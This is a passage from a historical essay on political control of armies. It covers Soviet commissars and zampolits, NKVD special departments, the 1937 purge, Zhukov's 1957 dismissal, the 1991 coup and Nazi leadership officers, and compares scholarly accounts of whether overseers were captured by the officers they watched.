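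This clears Zhukov of wanting to end party rule, but how the army was supervised still mattered to the party. If party meetings could not criticise commanders, and if Zheltov's office answered only to the minister, the leadership would have known mainly what the minister chose to report about the army. An entirely loyal minister could have caused this simply because he thought political officers wasted his commanders' time.

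### Was Zhukov a Bonaparte?

The accusation of Bonapartism, a general's coup against the party, suited Zhukov's reputation better than his conduct, and it seems to have become more explicit over time. CIA analysts writing in 1959 did not include it in their summary of the resolution's three charges. They found that no leading official had accused him of hostility to the party, apart from one marshal's passing remark about "revisionism". By 1962 Kletskov, a serving political officer, was writing of Zhukov's "Bonapartist course" in his diploma thesis at Tartu, *The October Plenum of the Central Committee*. *The Purge of Marshal Zhukov* (1963), an article in the *Slavic Review*, lists "adventurism and Bonapartism" among the official charges, which it gathers from the resolution, a speech by Marshal Konev and later statements.

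The evidence suggests that the party did not make a graver accusation against Zhukov to its own members in 1957 than it made in public. A Soviet source told American intelligence that the full letter to party organisations was substantially what the press had printed, according to the CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter Concerning Removal of Zhukov as Minister of Defense* (1957). Kramer, who could read the drafts of the letter, found nothing in it beyond the charges made at the meeting. Khrushchev did tell the Central Committee, without offering evidence, that in "another month or so" Zhukov would have wanted to put the Central Committee under the defence ministry.

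Khrushchev had some reason to be afraid, because he had nearly lost office in June 1957 and the army's support had helped him keep it. Abramova (2013), in *The Military Factor in the Internal Political Struggle in the USSR in June 1957*, argues from archives and memoirs that Zhukov played the key part in that crisis, while the CIA's analysts thought that Western observers had greatly exaggerated his role. If Abramova is right, Khrushchev had seen that his defence minister could decide who led the party. Deutscher (1957), in *Did Zhukov Carry De-Stalinisation Too Far?*, written soon after the dismissal, described strong opposition among officers to a return of Stalinist party controls and left open whether Zhukov's followers would fight back.

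No officer defended Zhukov before the Central Committee, and no major commander is known to have protested in the weeks that followed. Fear of the party explains some of this silence, but Zhukov had also made enemies. He was a harsh disciplinarian who reportedly forced a colonel to retire for being overweight and missing physical training, a decision Khrushchev reversed.

The best evidence against a plot is how Zhukov and the party leaders behaved. A man preparing to seize power would not have spent three weeks abroad and then flown home into the hands of his opponents. Nor did the leaders treat him as a conspirator. In 1953 the Central Committee had denounced Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, while he was in prison, and he was dead within six months. Zhukov, by contrast, spoke twice at the meeting that expelled him, and under its resolution the party secretariat was to find him another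 job.

The CIA's analysts also argued that party and security agents had penetrated the forces at every level to prevent a coup. That would have made a coup difficult, but it does not prove that Khrushchev felt safe. Kramer agrees that fear of a coup was not the motive, but warns that the records of the October meeting contain only what Khrushchev wanted the Central Committee to hear. When Kramer wrote, the notes of the Presidium's discussions were still closed. So the case that Zhukov planned no coup is strong, but much less is known about what Khrushchev privately thought Zhukov might do one day.

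### What the party tightened afterwards

Zhukov had cut the time for formal instruction in Marxism-Leninism, political economy and party history. After his removal, the Main Political Administration announced in mid-November 1957 that officers' classroom hours in political theory would more than double in the coming year, supposedly because the officers had asked for it. By 1959 every officer had to attend at least 50 hours of political lectures a year. These lectures would have done little to stop a minister from shielding his commanders from criticism.

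Other changes gave political officers more access. The Central Committee reportedly directed that the head of the Main Political Administration sit on the ministry's Supreme Military Council. In the military districts, the chief political officer also became a member of the district's Military Council. These had been separate posts, so at least half of the top political officers in the districts lost their jobs in the merger.

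In the spring of 1958 criticism widened faster than the leadership wanted, as party organisations in companies and battalions began to summon commanders to report on their work. *Red Star* described one party bureau that questioned a company commander about his unit's gunnery results and entered a reprimand on his record. The party secretary of a regiment complained that such reports infringed on the orders and commands that the Instructions of April 1957 had protected. By May the leadership was trying to restrain the party organisations. Under the rules that emerged, a unit's party organisation could discipline any member for party offences except the unit's two most powerful men, the commander and the political officer, who answered only to higher authorities.

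Zheltov soon left his post, moving around the new year to a senior position in the Central Committee's offices. General Filipp Golikov, a career soldier who had run the armoured forces academy, replaced him. The CIA study suggests several reasons, including Zheltov's unpopularity with commanders and a wish to reassure officers that no general purge was coming.

By the autumn of 1958 the official doctrine was that political work should raise discipline, strengthen unity of command and help units complete their combat training. Zhukov had asked for much the same in 1956. Golikov and the new defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, also proposed to move commanders into political posts and political officers into command, so that in time one man could do both jobs. The CIA's analysts doubted that the party would carry this out, because commanders greatly outnumbered political officers, who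 would probably start thinking like soldiers long before the commanders started thinking like party officials.

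## Secret-police surveillance of officers

A Soviet commander of the 1950s sat with his zampolit at party meetings and could often guess what he would tell the division, but he did not know which of his clerks, drivers or fellow officers were reporting to the special department. This was the secret-police section attached to his unit. In this kind of covert surveillance, informants secretly collect information about officers for an agency outside the army's chain of command.

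The head of a special department held a known post, and soldiers learned to be careful around him, but he concealed his informers and files. A commander could dispute a commissar's objection, but he could not answer a report he did not know existed. A special department also had no say over orders and acted afterwards, by recommending a dismissal or making an arrest.

### From the Cheka to the KGB

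The Cheka, the Bolsheviks' first secret police, set up the special departments in the winter of 1918–19, when former tsarist officers held most of the Red Army's commands. Each of the Cheka's successors inherited them, including the NKVD from 1934. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) describes the departments' networks of informants and their power to suggest that the army dismiss or arrest someone. A man could be dismissed for having a relative in political trouble, especially if he served in the ranks. He could be arrested for openly criticising the country's leaders.

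The Politburo set out the departments' duties in a decision of 11 January 1939, translated in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Concerning the Work of the NKVD Special Departments*. They were to recruit informers among servicemen and among civilians who dealt with the forces, and to investigate espionage, sabotage, treason and "counterrevolution", with powers of search and arrest. They had to coordinate arrests of soldiers and junior commanders with the district's military council, and arrests of more senior men with the defence commissariat in Moscow.

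A colonel had no part in either procedure. To arrest one of his majors, the special department had to deal with Moscow, and the decision did not require anyone to warn the colonel or show him the informers' reports. The commissariat's involvement did not guarantee a real check either. In May 1937 the police listed twenty-six men in the artillery administration whom arrested officers had named, and Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, ordered their arrest, according to *The Red Army and the Terror* (Whitewood, 2012).

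The government twice moved the departments into the defence commissariat. The first move, in February 1941, lasted five months, and the NKVD took them back the day after commissars returned to the regiments. In April 1943 Stalin again took military counterintelligence out of the NKVD and created SMERSH, short for the Russian words for "death to spies". Its chief, Viktor Abakumov, reported directly to Stalin, who was both defence commissar and head of the government, so the generals did not control it.

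SMERSH arrested the future novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, then an artillery captain, in February 1945 over remarks about Stalin in his letters to a friend. He recalled in *The Gulag Archipelago* that his brigade commander summoned him to headquarters for the arrest, and that the SMERSH officers protested when the commander hinted at the reason, saying he had no right to.

SMERSH returned to the state security ministry in 1946. From 1954 the special departments belonged to the KGB, where the Third Chief Directorate came to run them. Their official role was counterintelligence, but FAS's *Special Departments in the Armed Forces* describes much broader duties, including extensive political surveillance and security clearances. An officer who lost his clearance might see his career stall without facing an accusation he could contest.

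### How many informers

Soviet informer numbers are hard to establish because the KGB's files remain largely closed, but the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, are open. The Stasi's Main Department I watched the army and the border troops. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the department was responsible for just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees in 1986 and ran 22,585 informers in 1987.

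That is about one informer for every thirteen people, or seven or eight in a company of a hundred if the department had spread them evenly. The proportion inside the forces was lower because some informers were neither soldiers nor civilian employees. Wenzel notes in *Die Grenztruppen der DDR und die Schleusungen des MfS* that the department also smuggled agents across the border with West Germany, though it had fewer than 150 informers in the West. In 1989 it had 2,223 established posts, about half of them for officers who handled informers, so each handler had around twenty informers to meet, question and write up.

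The East German figures show how far a secret police could penetrate an army in peacetime if the state was willing to pay for it. With informers that common, an officer who wanted to complain about his general had to consider who was in the room, even if nobody there was an informer. The figures cannot substitute for Soviet ones, especially for the 1930s.

### How the case against Tukhachevsky grew

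Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky was Voroshilov's deputy and the Red Army's leading strategist. On 11 June 1937 a closed military court condemned him and seven other senior officers to death on a false charge of a "military-fascist plot" with Nazi Germany. The Soviet Supreme Court cleared them in January 1957.

The first direct testimony against Tukhachevsky and other commanders came from the secret police officers who had been guarding the army. Nikolai Yezhov, who had taken over the NKVD in September 1936, accused his predecessor, Genrikh Yagoda, of failing to expose followers of the exiled Trotsky, and began to purge Yagoda's people. In March 1937 he told a meeting of NKVD officers that M. I. Gai, the head of the special departments, and Gai's deputy were German spies. Both were in prison by early April, and at the end of the month, under interrogation, they linked the commanders to a planned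 coup. Whitewood thinks Gai's word carried weight because he had attended the high command's meetings. The secret police had also spent years building up allegations of plots in the army, so its officers knew what a military conspiracy was supposed to look like.

Stalin did not act at once on these confessions. On 10 May the leadership sent Tukhachevsky to command the Volga district, a demotion but a strange way to treat a man whom it believed to be planning a coup. Whitewood takes this as a sign that Stalin doubted the evidence and wanted more. Yezhov's interrogators supplied it:

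- On 6 May they arrested a brigade commander named Medvedev, who within four days had confessed to belonging to a Trotskyist organisation along with Tukhachevsky and five other senior officers.
- Boris Feldman, a senior officer arrested on 15 May, named more than forty officers and political workers.
- Vitaly Primakov, who had denied everything for nine months, gave in and on 21 May named Tukhachevsky and forty others.
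- Police arrested Tukhachevsky on 22 May, and he had confessed by the end of the month. The transcript of his confession has blood on it.

Each confession seemed to corroborate the rest, but the same interrogators had obtained them all and already knew what earlier prisoners had said. Forty agreeing statements obtained this way are little better evidence than one. The police also used old files. On 13 May they sent Yezhov a report on Tukhachevsky that included testimony from a 1930 investigation of former tsarist officers and a rumour that he dreamed of being a marshal under German command. Stalin had known of the 1930 accusations for years and had still promoted Tukhachevsky.

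Ordinary events in the officers' careers also became evidence. The accused had spent long periods in the 1920s and early 1930s training with the German army on official assignments, and their contacts there now looked like espionage. A 1930 dispute over Tukhachevsky's ambitious rearmament plan was now treated as "wrecking", the Soviet term for deliberate economic or military damage. When Voroshilov presented the case to the army's Military Council at the start of June, some of the commanders there found their own names in the transcripts. Two of the men Primakov had named, Pavel Dybenko and Boris Shaposhnikov, then served as judges at Tukhachevsky's trial.

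Older histories often give a central role to a forged dossier that German intelligence supposedly passed to Stalin through the Czechoslovak president, Edvard Beneš. In some versions of the story, the Soviet police ordered the forgery. Yezhov's men hardly needed a forged dossier, since they could produce as many confessions as the case required.

### How many officers the army lost

Stalin told the Military Council that 300 to 400 people had been arrested in the plot. In the nine days after the trial, police arrested another 980 senior officers. Whitewood estimates that the purge of 1937 and 1938 affected at least 35,000 army leaders. Zakharov and Sonin cite nearly 10,000 arrests and 24,000 officers whom the army discharged and never reinstated. If the 35,000 and 24,000 figures count the same kinds of men, about 11,000 were eventually reinstated.

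Estimates used to be higher. HistoryNet, a popular history site, reports that historians once thought the purge had taken as many as 50,000 officers out of 100,000, and that the true share was at most 12.5 per cent. The army was also commissioning new officers quickly, almost 14,000 in 1937 and 57,000 in 1938. But new lieutenants could not replace corps commanders, and the purge fell hardest on the top. Zakharov and Sonin traced 1,864 officers who held ranks equivalent to general:

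| Fate by the end of 1939 | Number |
|---|---|
| Executed | at least 780 |
| Died awaiting trial, or killed themselves during arrest | 30 |
| Convicted and sent to the camps | up to 161 |
| Arrested and later released without conviction | at least 117 |
| Fate unknown | 127 |

At least 95 of the 117 released men went back to the armed forces, many to their old posts.

Zakharov and Sonin also found that higher rank, foreign contacts and non-Russian origin raised an officer's risk of being purged, and that Latvians suffered especially badly. Of two generals of equal rank, the younger was more likely to be purged. They treat the younger general as the more able, since he had risen faster, and conclude that Stalin was removing his most competent officers as a precaution. They note that the army also promoted younger men faster in 1941 and 1942, when it needed talent. The inference is reasonable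 but indirect, because a man who rises quickly may also have a powerful patron or look ambitious to a suspicious ruler.

Whitewood disagrees about the motive. He argues that Stalin came to believe, wrongly, that foreign agents had infiltrated the army, and purged it reluctantly and late. The hesitant transfers of May 1937 fit this account better than they fit a long-prepared purge. But Zakharov and Sonin found only a weak link between a general's arrest and the arrest of his superior or subordinate, and many of Tukhachevsky's former subordinates escaped. They ought to have been in greater danger if Stalin had been trying to eliminate a network. Among generals at least, the chain of confessions may have been used more to supply charges than to select victims.

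Whichever account of Stalin is right, the special departments had not told him that his commanders were loyal, which was what he most needed to know. Their surveillance was meant to make his beliefs more accurate, but in 1937 it made them less accurate.

### Why accusing was safer than keeping quiet

Suppose in July 1937 a captain hears a colleague say that he no longer knows whom to believe. If the captain reports him and the colleague is harmless, the captain is unlikely to suffer for it. Stalin had told the Military Council that reports from below would be useful even if they contained only "5% of truth". If the captain says nothing and the police later arrest his colleague, the captain will have to explain why he kept quiet. Reporting is therefore the safer choice, whatever he thinks of his colleague.

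Senior officials faced the same pressure. Yezhov attacked Yagoda for holding back, and Whitewood suggests that Feldman came under suspicion because he had tried to restrain the arrests in 1936. Voroshilov had defended the army's record as late as that winter, but by May he was warning Stalin of spies throughout the ranks. At the Military Council he had to explain why he had not suspected his own deputy, Tukhachevsky, who was accused of being a German agent. He pleaded ignorance and complained that nobody present had ever sent him a warning. Dybenko replied that he had voiced doubts about Tukhachevsky years before, and Voroshilov told him he should have put them in writing.

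Thousands of people now put their accusations in writing. By August 1937 the new head of the army's political administration was describing a flood of more than ten thousand recent letters. He put total discharges at about 10,000 and arrests at 1,217, so most of the officers who lost their posts in these months did not go to prison. Many lost them through open denunciation and a vote of their local party organisation, without any secret informer. Some accusers wanted a rival's job, some believed what they wrote and some were frightened. The commander of the Urals district, whom police arrested in May, had reported in April that men there made "a lot of noise" about sabotage to insure themselves against blame for their own mistakes.

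On 21 June Voroshilov and Yezhov offered immunity to any officer who confessed his links to the conspirators. Very few came forward. The special departments planned to investigate those who did, and Whitewood is certain that some of them were arrested.

The leadership slowly began to correct the purge. In January 1938 the Central Committee criticised expulsions based on false evidence. In March the head of the officer personnel section, reviewing complaints, reported that the grounds for dismissal were insufficient in the overwhelming majority of cases and that nobody had checked the incriminating material. The leadership blamed the local party organisations, although they had done what the army newspaper urged the previous June. Hundreds of thousands of people outside the army died in the terror before Stalin replaced Yezhov in November 1938.

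### What the special departments caught

Military counterintelligence also faced real threats, because foreign states spied on the Red Army and the army was careless with its secrets. One officer said in March 1937 that no month passed without some department of the defence commissariat losing a secret document. The previous month somebody had left one in a drawer at the National hotel in Moscow. Police records show 113 espionage cases against servicemen in 1932 and 224 in 1933, though Zakharov and Sonin say it is impossible to tell how many were genuine.

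There was also an argument for having outsiders watch officers. Voroshilov and other senior men complained of "family circles" in which officers promoted their friends, wrote flattering reports on their units and shielded one another from inspection. Whitewood thinks some officers may have protected one another in this way. A commander's own reports are unreliable when his officers all owe him their jobs. The special departments did not depend on him for promotion, so they had a better chance of learning about such arrangements.

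The best figures come from a memorandum to Lavrenty Beria, Yezhov's successor at the NKVD, as given in the Bukovsky Archive's *Wartime Arrests & Executions* (2017). It covers the period from the German invasion to 10 October 1941. In that time, special departments and NKVD blocking troops detained 657,364 servicemen who had deserted or fallen behind their units, and sent 632,486 of them back to the front in new formations. The special departments arrested 25,878, including 8,772 deserters, 3,987 spreaders of rumours and 1,505 spies. Firing squads shot 10,321 people.

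Returning over 600,000 stragglers to a collapsing front was plainly useful to the army. The police did this work openly at roadblocks and needed few secret informers. About 6 per cent of those arrested, 1,505 people, were classed as spies. Some were surely German agents, but the NKVD decided for itself who counted as a spy and had little time for careful investigation in these months. Four years earlier, it had falsely identified hundreds of generals as spies.

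Later wartime claims are more impressive. Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military history blog, states that the NKVD turned 80 captured agents with radios in the eighteen months to September 1943, and had run 185 such double agents by the end of the war. If that is accurate, they were genuine German agents, because the Germans in radio contact with them had to recognise them as their own. However, much of the evidence for such successes comes from the service that claims them. In a review for the CIA of a Russian collection of documents on the battle for Moscow, Fischer pointed out that its chief editor ran the archives of the Federal Security Service, the KGB's successor, and found that the series portrays the NKVD as patriotic and heroic.

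### Who watched the watchers

Stalin controlled his security chiefs by replacing them. Yagoda was executed in 1938 and Yezhov in 1940, after confessions much like those their own interrogators had extracted. This kept any one chief from becoming too strong, but it made the surveillance less reliable. A new chief could prove himself by finding enemies his predecessor had missed, as Yezhov did with Gai. After Beria replaced Yezhov in 1938, however, arrests in the army fell, and most of the generals who were released without conviction came out in 1939 and 1940.

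Six of the eight officers who tried Tukhachevsky in 1937 were dead within eighteen months, according to Warfare History Network, a popular magazine. One of them, General Belov, had told the writer Ilya Ehrenburg that he expected to be in the place of the accused tomorrow.

After Stalin died in March 1953, nobody could dismiss a security chief on his own authority. Beria took over an enlarged interior ministry that included the secret police, its special departments in the army and the Kremlin guards. His colleagues in the Presidium feared that he would use them to seize power, and they could hardly ask his own men to arrest him, so Khrushchev and his allies turned to the army. On 26 June, during a meeting in the Kremlin, Marshal Zhukov, General Kirill Moskalenko of the Moscow air defences and several other armed officers entered from a neighbouring room and arrested Beria. They held him on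 army premises, out of reach of his ministry. In December a special court under Marshal Konev sentenced him to death, and an army general shot him.

The participants later disagreed about who had led the operation against Beria, but in all the well-known versions he was taken by surprise. His ministry had informers throughout the armed forces, and none of them warned him in time. The planners were a handful of politicians and generals who spoke face to face and did not need to tell any regiment until the last moment. A network of clerks and lieutenants could report a battalion's complaints about its rations but was unlikely to hear those conversations. A few generals planning their own coup could have kept it from the special departments in much the same way.

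Beria's colleagues survived because the army was separate from the security police and still took orders from the Presidium. This gives some weight to the 1957 charge that Zhukov, who had been in the room when officers seized Beria, wanted soldiers to head the KGB and the Interior Ministry. If a defence minister's own men had run the security police, the Presidium would have had no separate force to arrest him.

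## Do overseers stay separate from the officers they oversee?

The special departments kept their distance from officers by hiding their informers, but a political officer lived in the same garrison as his commander and needed the commander's help to do his job. Economists call a regulator captured when it starts to protect the companies it is supposed to police. Officers have captured an overseer in the same sense when he protects them from the ruler who appointed him.

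Western scholars argued for decades about how far commissars in the Soviet army had come to side with the officers they oversaw. They also disagreed about whether the party and the officers had different interests. If the two wanted the same things, a commissar could side with the officers without abandoning the party.

### Three views of the party and the army

*The Soviet Army and the Communist Party* (Kolkowicz, 1966), written for the American research institute RAND, describes the two institutions as in conflict. Under Stalin, the party dominated the army through an elaborate system of control and indoctrination. The power struggle after his death weakened that system, while complex new weapons made officers harder to replace. *The Soviet Union I* (Petersen, 2003), lecture notes for an MIT course, lists the values that Kolkowicz thought were at odds. Officers prized elite status, autonomy,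 the nation and heroism, while the party wanted equality, subordination, internationalism and anonymity. The party therefore controlled the officers with privileges, indoctrination, purges and informers.

According to RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966), commanders faced criticism from party functionaries, political assistants and subordinates of all ranks, and the party kept them guessing about their standing. Party leaders knowingly accepted the resulting damage to morale and efficiency. Kolkowicz (1966), in *A General and the Apparatchiks*, described how the party tried Major General Rogatiuk for "uncommunist" behaviour in a ritual designed to humiliate him. Soviet publishers printed the story as a warning to other officers.

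William Odom, an American army officer and Soviet specialist, thought the party had little military opposition to control. In Perlmutter and LeoGrande's summary, he argued that party and army were both elitist and nationalistic, and that the army was "an administrative arm of the party". He saw a dispute over missiles as one between party members with different jobs, much like a dispute between the ministers for steel and farming. Lepingwell (1992), in *Soviet Civil-Military Relations and the August Coup*, notes that Odom also rejected the idea of a distinct "military mind". Party membership gives his view some support. The CIA (1980) estimated that over 90 per cent of the Soviet military belonged to the party or its youth league, though anyone who wanted a career had good reason to join whatever he believed.

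In *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, Colton (1979) argued that political officers had mostly been "allies rather than adversaries" of their commanders. The army stayed obedient because its interests overlapped with the party's, so its officers had little reason to use force. Colton therefore asked how far officers took part in politics, and on which questions, from the army's internal affairs to matters concerning all of society. He thought the army could play a much larger political role than it had. According to Petersen's notes, he also predicted that the army would act collectively to protect itself if a government did the kind of things Mikhail Gorbachev later did.

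Odom called Colton's argument "vintage Kolkowicz" because asking how far soldiers intervene in politics assumes that they stand outside the party. Perlmutter and LeoGrande thought Kolkowicz, Odom and Colton were describing different parts of one relationship. In their view, party and army rarely disagreed about ideology, the army bargained for its interests in ordinary politics, and in a crisis rival party factions tried to enlist it against each other.

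### When a zampolit finds a fault

Suppose a regiment reports that 90 of its 100 trucks are fit for service, but its political officer (zampolit) counts only 70. His response depends on which account of the army is right. The following predictions are inferences from each scholar's premises.

If Kolkowicz is right, the zampolit tells the division when the colonel lies about the trucks, because the zampolit's own career depends on the party and the party wants him to expose commanders who lie. The colonel knows this and tries to keep him away from the trucks.

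On Odom's account, the zampolit (political officer) and the colonel are the same sort of man. If every regiment rounds its figures up and the party has always been content with the result, neither sees anything wrong. But either would be shocked by a lieutenant who mocked the Politburo, and would report him.

Colton's zampolit sees the fault, but the division will judge him partly by the state of the regiment, so reporting 70 trucks would hurt him as well as the colonel. He helps the colonel find spare parts and lets the figure of 90 stand. He might still report something that reflected only on the colonel, such as a drinking habit.

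The division hears nothing from either Odom's zampolit or Colton's. How much it can learn from that silence depends on how likely the zampolit is to report a real shortage. Suppose that one regiment in five has a serious shortage, and that an independent zampolit reports four out of five of the shortages that exist. If he reports nothing, the chance of a shortage falls from 20 per cent to about 5. A captured zampolit might report only one shortage in ten, so his silence lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent. The division would be nearly as well informed without the captured zampolit, but it can't tell his silence from the independent one's unless it sends someone else to count the trucks.

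Shared values between officers and zampolits (political deputies) help the ruler more in judging loyalty than in checking equipment. If both believe in the regime, a report that the regiment is loyal is probably true, but they can still send in a false count of its trucks.

### How good is the evidence for cooperation?

A reviewer quoted by Colton's publisher credits him with surveying all the available Soviet military press and some of the party and government press, and with making extensive use of wartime commanders' published memoirs. These sources can show what commanders and political officers said about each other in public, but they are much weaker evidence of what a commander and his political officer concealed together.

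A retired general who published his memoirs in the Soviet Union had little to gain by describing his commissar as a fool or a spy, so a warm portrait is weak evidence of how the two got along. Newspapers also printed stories of conflict, but they often chose them as lessons, as with Rogatiuk and the Far Eastern commander whom the press rebuked in 1957. Historians will therefore tend to find comradeship in the memoirs and conflict in the published scandals, and are unlikely to find successful cover-ups in either.

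Evidence that wasn't published to make the army look harmonious is more reliable. Colton found that Stalin's purge struck political officers as hard as commanders, which would be odd if Stalin had trusted them to watch the commanders. Under the 1958 rules, the unit's party organisation could discipline neither the commander nor the political officer. But the CIA wrote in 1980 that the system had caused friction between political officers and professional soldiers.

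Cooperation could also break down quickly. According to Petersen's summary of an essay by the historian Roger Reese, ordinary party organisations inside units, rather than the political administration, carried out most of the army's purge. Their members were the officers' own colleagues, who had good reason to shield one another in a normal year, but in 1937 keeping quiet became dangerous. This kind of capture seems to last only while keeping quiet is safer than informing on colleagues.

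If Herspring is right that early confrontation gave way to symbiosis, in which political and line officers depended on each other, Kolkowicz could be right about one period and Colton about another. Kolkowicz himself moved some way towards this view. Lepingwell notes that by 1982 Kolkowicz had found a degree of accommodation between military and civilian leaders.

Herspring explains the symbiosis by saying that officers came to share the regime's values, which is close to Odom's view. But it could also arise if political officers took on the regiment's values, and that would be much worse for the party. Political officers and commanders would get on equally well in either case, so their cooperation doesn't show which of them has changed.

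### August 1991

On 20 August 1991 Gorbachev, the Soviet president and party leader, was due to sign a new union treaty that would move power from Moscow to the republics. On 18 August a group of senior officials cut him off at his holiday house in Crimea, and the next day an eight-man State Committee declared an emergency. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (Institute for National Strategic Studies, 1995) gives the fullest account of the army's part and names Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, as the apparent ringleader. Marshal Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, said he joined to stop the treaty, which he thought would break up the union.

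Both of the army's oversight systems now reported to the plotters. The KGB ran military counterintelligence, so a special department officer who heard of the plot would have been working for its leader. The reforms of 1990 and early 1991 had turned the Main Political Administration into the Military-Political Administration of the Ministry of Defence, reversing a name change the party had made in October 1957 while taking back control from Zhukov. A political officer who wanted to warn Gorbachev through the usual channel would therefore have gone through Yazov's ministry.

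Many political officers may not have wanted to warn Gorbachev of the August 1991 coup. Petersen (2003), in *The Soviet Union II*, summarises Lepingwell as saying that the political administration was not against the coup and had come to identify with the army's professional interests. The summary is very brief, and Lepingwell cautions that the administration was not united, since some prominent reformers, including Dmitri Volkogonov, had served in it. These reformers were apparently a minority. If the summary is accurate, the overseers had come to side with the officers they oversaw, as Colton had expected.

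The commanders' conduct was more mixed. On the morning of 18 August Yazov gave the high command its tasks, and there is no evidence that anyone refused. Tanks entered Moscow on time. At midday on 20 August, General Pavel Grachev of the airborne forces and General Boris Gromov of the Interior Ministry planned an attack with KGB officials on the White House, the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. Grachev later said he had thought the idea dubious but "kept my opinion to myself". He and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, were also talking privately to Yeltsin's side.

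That night Yazov heard how large the crowds around the White House were and ordered the troops to halt. The next morning the ministry's leaders decided to withdraw them from the city.

Accounts differ on whether the army disobeyed. According to *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), an opinion column in The Moscow Times, military leaders refused an order to use force against unarmed protesters. Lepingwell cites Grachev's statement that he disregarded the ministry's orders. The Institute for National Strategic Studies finds that only a few troops went over to Yeltsin and that Yazov never gave the order to advance, because he feared a massacre and perhaps a civil war. This last version is the most convincing, because Grachev had a strong motive to present himself as a resister once the coup had failed, and he soon became Russia's defence minister. He had also attended planning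 sessions with the KGB before the coup.

The commanders who held back were not necessarily democrats. U.S. Naval Institute's *Russian Bonaparte* (1993) cites a May 1991 discussion in which Admiral Chernavin, the head of the navy, said the military would not be averse to running the country if the state became paralysed. The Moscow Times gives a more practical reason for their caution. The plotters would not put their orders in writing, and the generals expected to be blamed for any bloodshed. One man who had received such orders complained that since 1988 every instruction to send troops against civilians had come by telephone, and that Gorbachev had then acted as if he knew nothing about it.

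### How the three accounts fared

Lepingwell uses the coup to compare two models based on Huntington's two kinds of control. The subjective model, also Kolkowicz's, predicts that an army is dangerous whenever the leadership is changing or weak, while the objective model predicts that it stays out of politics at such times. Lepingwell finds that the objective model fits better. He attributes the army's involvement to threats to its autonomy and the country's unity, the spread of politics within its ranks, and the regime's loss of legitimacy. Professionalism then made many officers reluctant to go further, which left the army paralysed.

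His comparison counts against Kolkowicz, because the army as a whole did not rise against the party. A KGB chief led the plot, civilians sat on the committee, and the dispute divided officers from one another as well as from politicians. But Kolkowicz had also seen that the party's controls weakened when its leaders fought among themselves, and in 1991 those controls hardly worked at all.

The details of the coup help to distinguish Odom's account from Colton's, which Lepingwell's two models do not. Odom's claim of shared values holds for many of the top generals, who were close to the conservative wing of the party. Twelve servicemen, including General Albert Makashov, sat on the central committee of the conservative Russian Communist Party. Sharing the party's values did not make these generals loyal to Gorbachev, because by 1991 the party was split and he led only one side of it. Odom's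 claim is weaker further down the ranks. The political scientist Stephen Meyer, in Petersen's summary, describes a generation gap in which older officers were communists and junior officers had favoured the democratic opposition in the 1989 elections.

The party's overseers were badly placed to measure this gap. In 1990 the political administration surveyed the troops about their support for the party, and Lepingwell warns that a survey from that source was far more likely to overstate support than understate it. Votes cast in the barracks were also a poor measure. When Makashov ran for the Russian presidency in June 1991, he won 95 per cent of the vote in military construction units in the Samara district, but only 24 to 36 per cent among students at the local military school. Lepingwell suspects fraud in the construction units.

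Colton was right that officers would react to an attack on their interests. In December 1990 the chief of the general staff and the heads of the ground forces and navy signed a call for emergency rule. But Colton expected the army to act as one body, and it did not do so in the August 1991 coup. General Novozhilov, who commanded troops in the Far East, said that half the army had backed the coup, though he later seemed to retreat from the claim. Perlmutter and LeoGrande describe factions competing for the army's help in a crisis, which fits these events better than any of the three theories alone.

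The collapse that followed divided the army further. *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union* compares the fifteen Soviet republics and finds that subordinates defected in thirteen of them and commanders in only three. Decades of political work had not secured the loyalty of the lower ranks, though the collapse of the state was a harder test of loyalty than any peacetime army faces. Most of the army did nothing. The National Interest's *Paper Bear* (1999), a review of Odom's later book on the collapse, calls this passivity unexpected. It is easier to understand if Odom was right that the army was an arm of the party, since by then nobody at the top was directing it.

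After the coup, the new military leadership planned to discharge about a third of the political administration's staff, including a much higher share of its generals. Many of the others were to retrain as personnel assistants to commanders or move to a new directorate for combat readiness. The leadership would hardly have wanted these men assisting commanders if it had seen them as the party's spies.

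### What the archives have changed

Historians know most about the top of the system. Because senior commanders joined the moves against Zhukov in 1957, his fall no longer looks like simply a victory of the party over the army. Zheltov's complaint to the Presidium shows that an overseer could report successfully. A regimental zampolit could bypass his colonel as Zheltov bypassed Zhukov, but afterwards he had to return to the same mess hall as the colonel.

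Archival research has so far revealed less about ordinary regiments. *Surveillance Reports of National Units of the Red Army Political Departments* addresses the right question, whether commissars reported what Moscow had told them to report. It uses files in Estonia and Latvia because the main Russian military archive was not accessible. To find out whether zampolits hid faults, a historian would also have to compare a zampolit's reports with an independent record of the same regiment from the same months, such as an inspection or a special department's file, and count the faults he had left out. The KGB's files remain largely closed, so for the years Colton wrote about, nobody can yet say how often a zampolit left a false figure uncorrected.

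## Indoctrination without a veto: Nazi leadership officers and the July 1944 plot

A Soviet zampolit who let a false truck count stand was at least supposed to know the state of his regiment. Nazi Germany's political officers had no such duty. They practised indoctrination, a form of control that tries to change what soldiers want without inspecting what they do. Where it works, an officer will refuse a treasonable order without supervision. But he has to recognise the order as treasonable, and ideological training doesn't help him judge whether a message from headquarters is genuine.

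### How the leadership officers came about

The army swore allegiance to Hitler by name on 2 August 1934, and *Impact of German Military Resistance Movements Upon Field Commanders* (Hardesty, 1964) stresses how seriously German officers took the inviolability of an oath. After the defeat outside Moscow in December 1941, Hitler also wanted the army to believe in National Socialism. He took command of the army himself and told his chief of staff, Franz Halder, that anyone could manage a bit of operational command, but that the commander-in-chief's task was to educate the army in National Socialism. The historian Waldemar Besson quotes the remark in *Zur Geschichte des nationalsozialistischen Führungsoffiziers* (1961), his edition of files from the Nazi Party Chancellery, the party's head office.

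In July 1942 the army high command told every headquarters to name an officer for ideological education. An order of May 1943, which Besson attributes to General Friedrich Fromm, put one in every battalion of the Replacement Army, Fromm's home command, which trained recruits and returned recovered soldiers to the front. The order created no new posts and suggested using wounded officers who faced a long recovery. Each officer was to look after about three military hospitals, visiting each one every ten days to give a talk of 20 to 30 minutes followed by discussion.

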